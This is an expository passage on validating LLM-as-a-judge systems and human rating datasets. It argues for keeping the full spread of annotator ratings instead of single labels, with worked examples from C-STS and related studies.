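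Suppose 100 items like the one that compares two diners with three are rated without the special counting rule. People consider both 1 and 4 reasonable but always give a 4 when they have to choose. Model A also rates both as reasonable but gives a 1 when it has to choose. Model B rates only 4 as reasonable. On the forced choices, B agrees with people on every item and A on none, even though only A matches people on which ratings are reasonable.

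Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, models selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In simulations in an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), collecting three human ratings per item instead of one helped more than the choice of agreement measure did. One rating per item on a clearly specified task was also as useful as three on an ambiguous one.

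Tu and colleagues' counting rule specifies the C-STS task in this way, so a single label is reasonable for explicit counts. The rule does not cover conditions such as the location of trash, where ratings of 1, 2 and 3 can all be defended.

### Keeping the spread of ratings

For items like these, a dataset can store all the ratings instead of one corrected label. If four people rate a pair 1, 1, 5 and 5, the average is 3, and a system that answers 3 gets full marks even though nobody gave that rating. With the separate ratings, an evaluator can use the average, accept any rating that at least a quarter of people gave, or compare the system's probabilities with the human distribution. Wang and colleagues' Chinese similarity data suggest that such clear splits are uncommon, and that an average of four ratings is unstable for contentious pairs.

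Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, then include that ambiguity in the final result. For example, if 300 of 1,000 texts clearly concern fiscal policy, 600 clearly don't and 100 are ambiguous, the share concerning fiscal policy is between 30% and 40%. A benchmark score could also be given as a range.

The main objection is cost, since a spread requires several human ratings per item. Using models instead can produce a much narrower spread than the human one, because models tend to make the same choices as one another. The alternative annotator test doesn't detect this, because it scores a rater highest for always giving the panel's average. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, which a model also fails if it makes the ratings noticeably more consistent than people's. In their simulations of a divided population, a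 model that followed the majority usually passed the original test, while one that followed the minority rarely did when the majority was large.

Some of the spread is also error. When a worker has misread a sentence, storing the rating as a different point of view would be a mistake. People still have to review the ratings and mark the errors, as the annotators did for *VariErr NLI*.

Much of this would take a re-rating project almost no extra work. The C-STS procedure already produced three ratings for every item. Publishing them separately, with the justifications and the exact prompt, would let other researchers take the median, apply the counting rule to the items it covers, or find the pairs whose ratings differed most.
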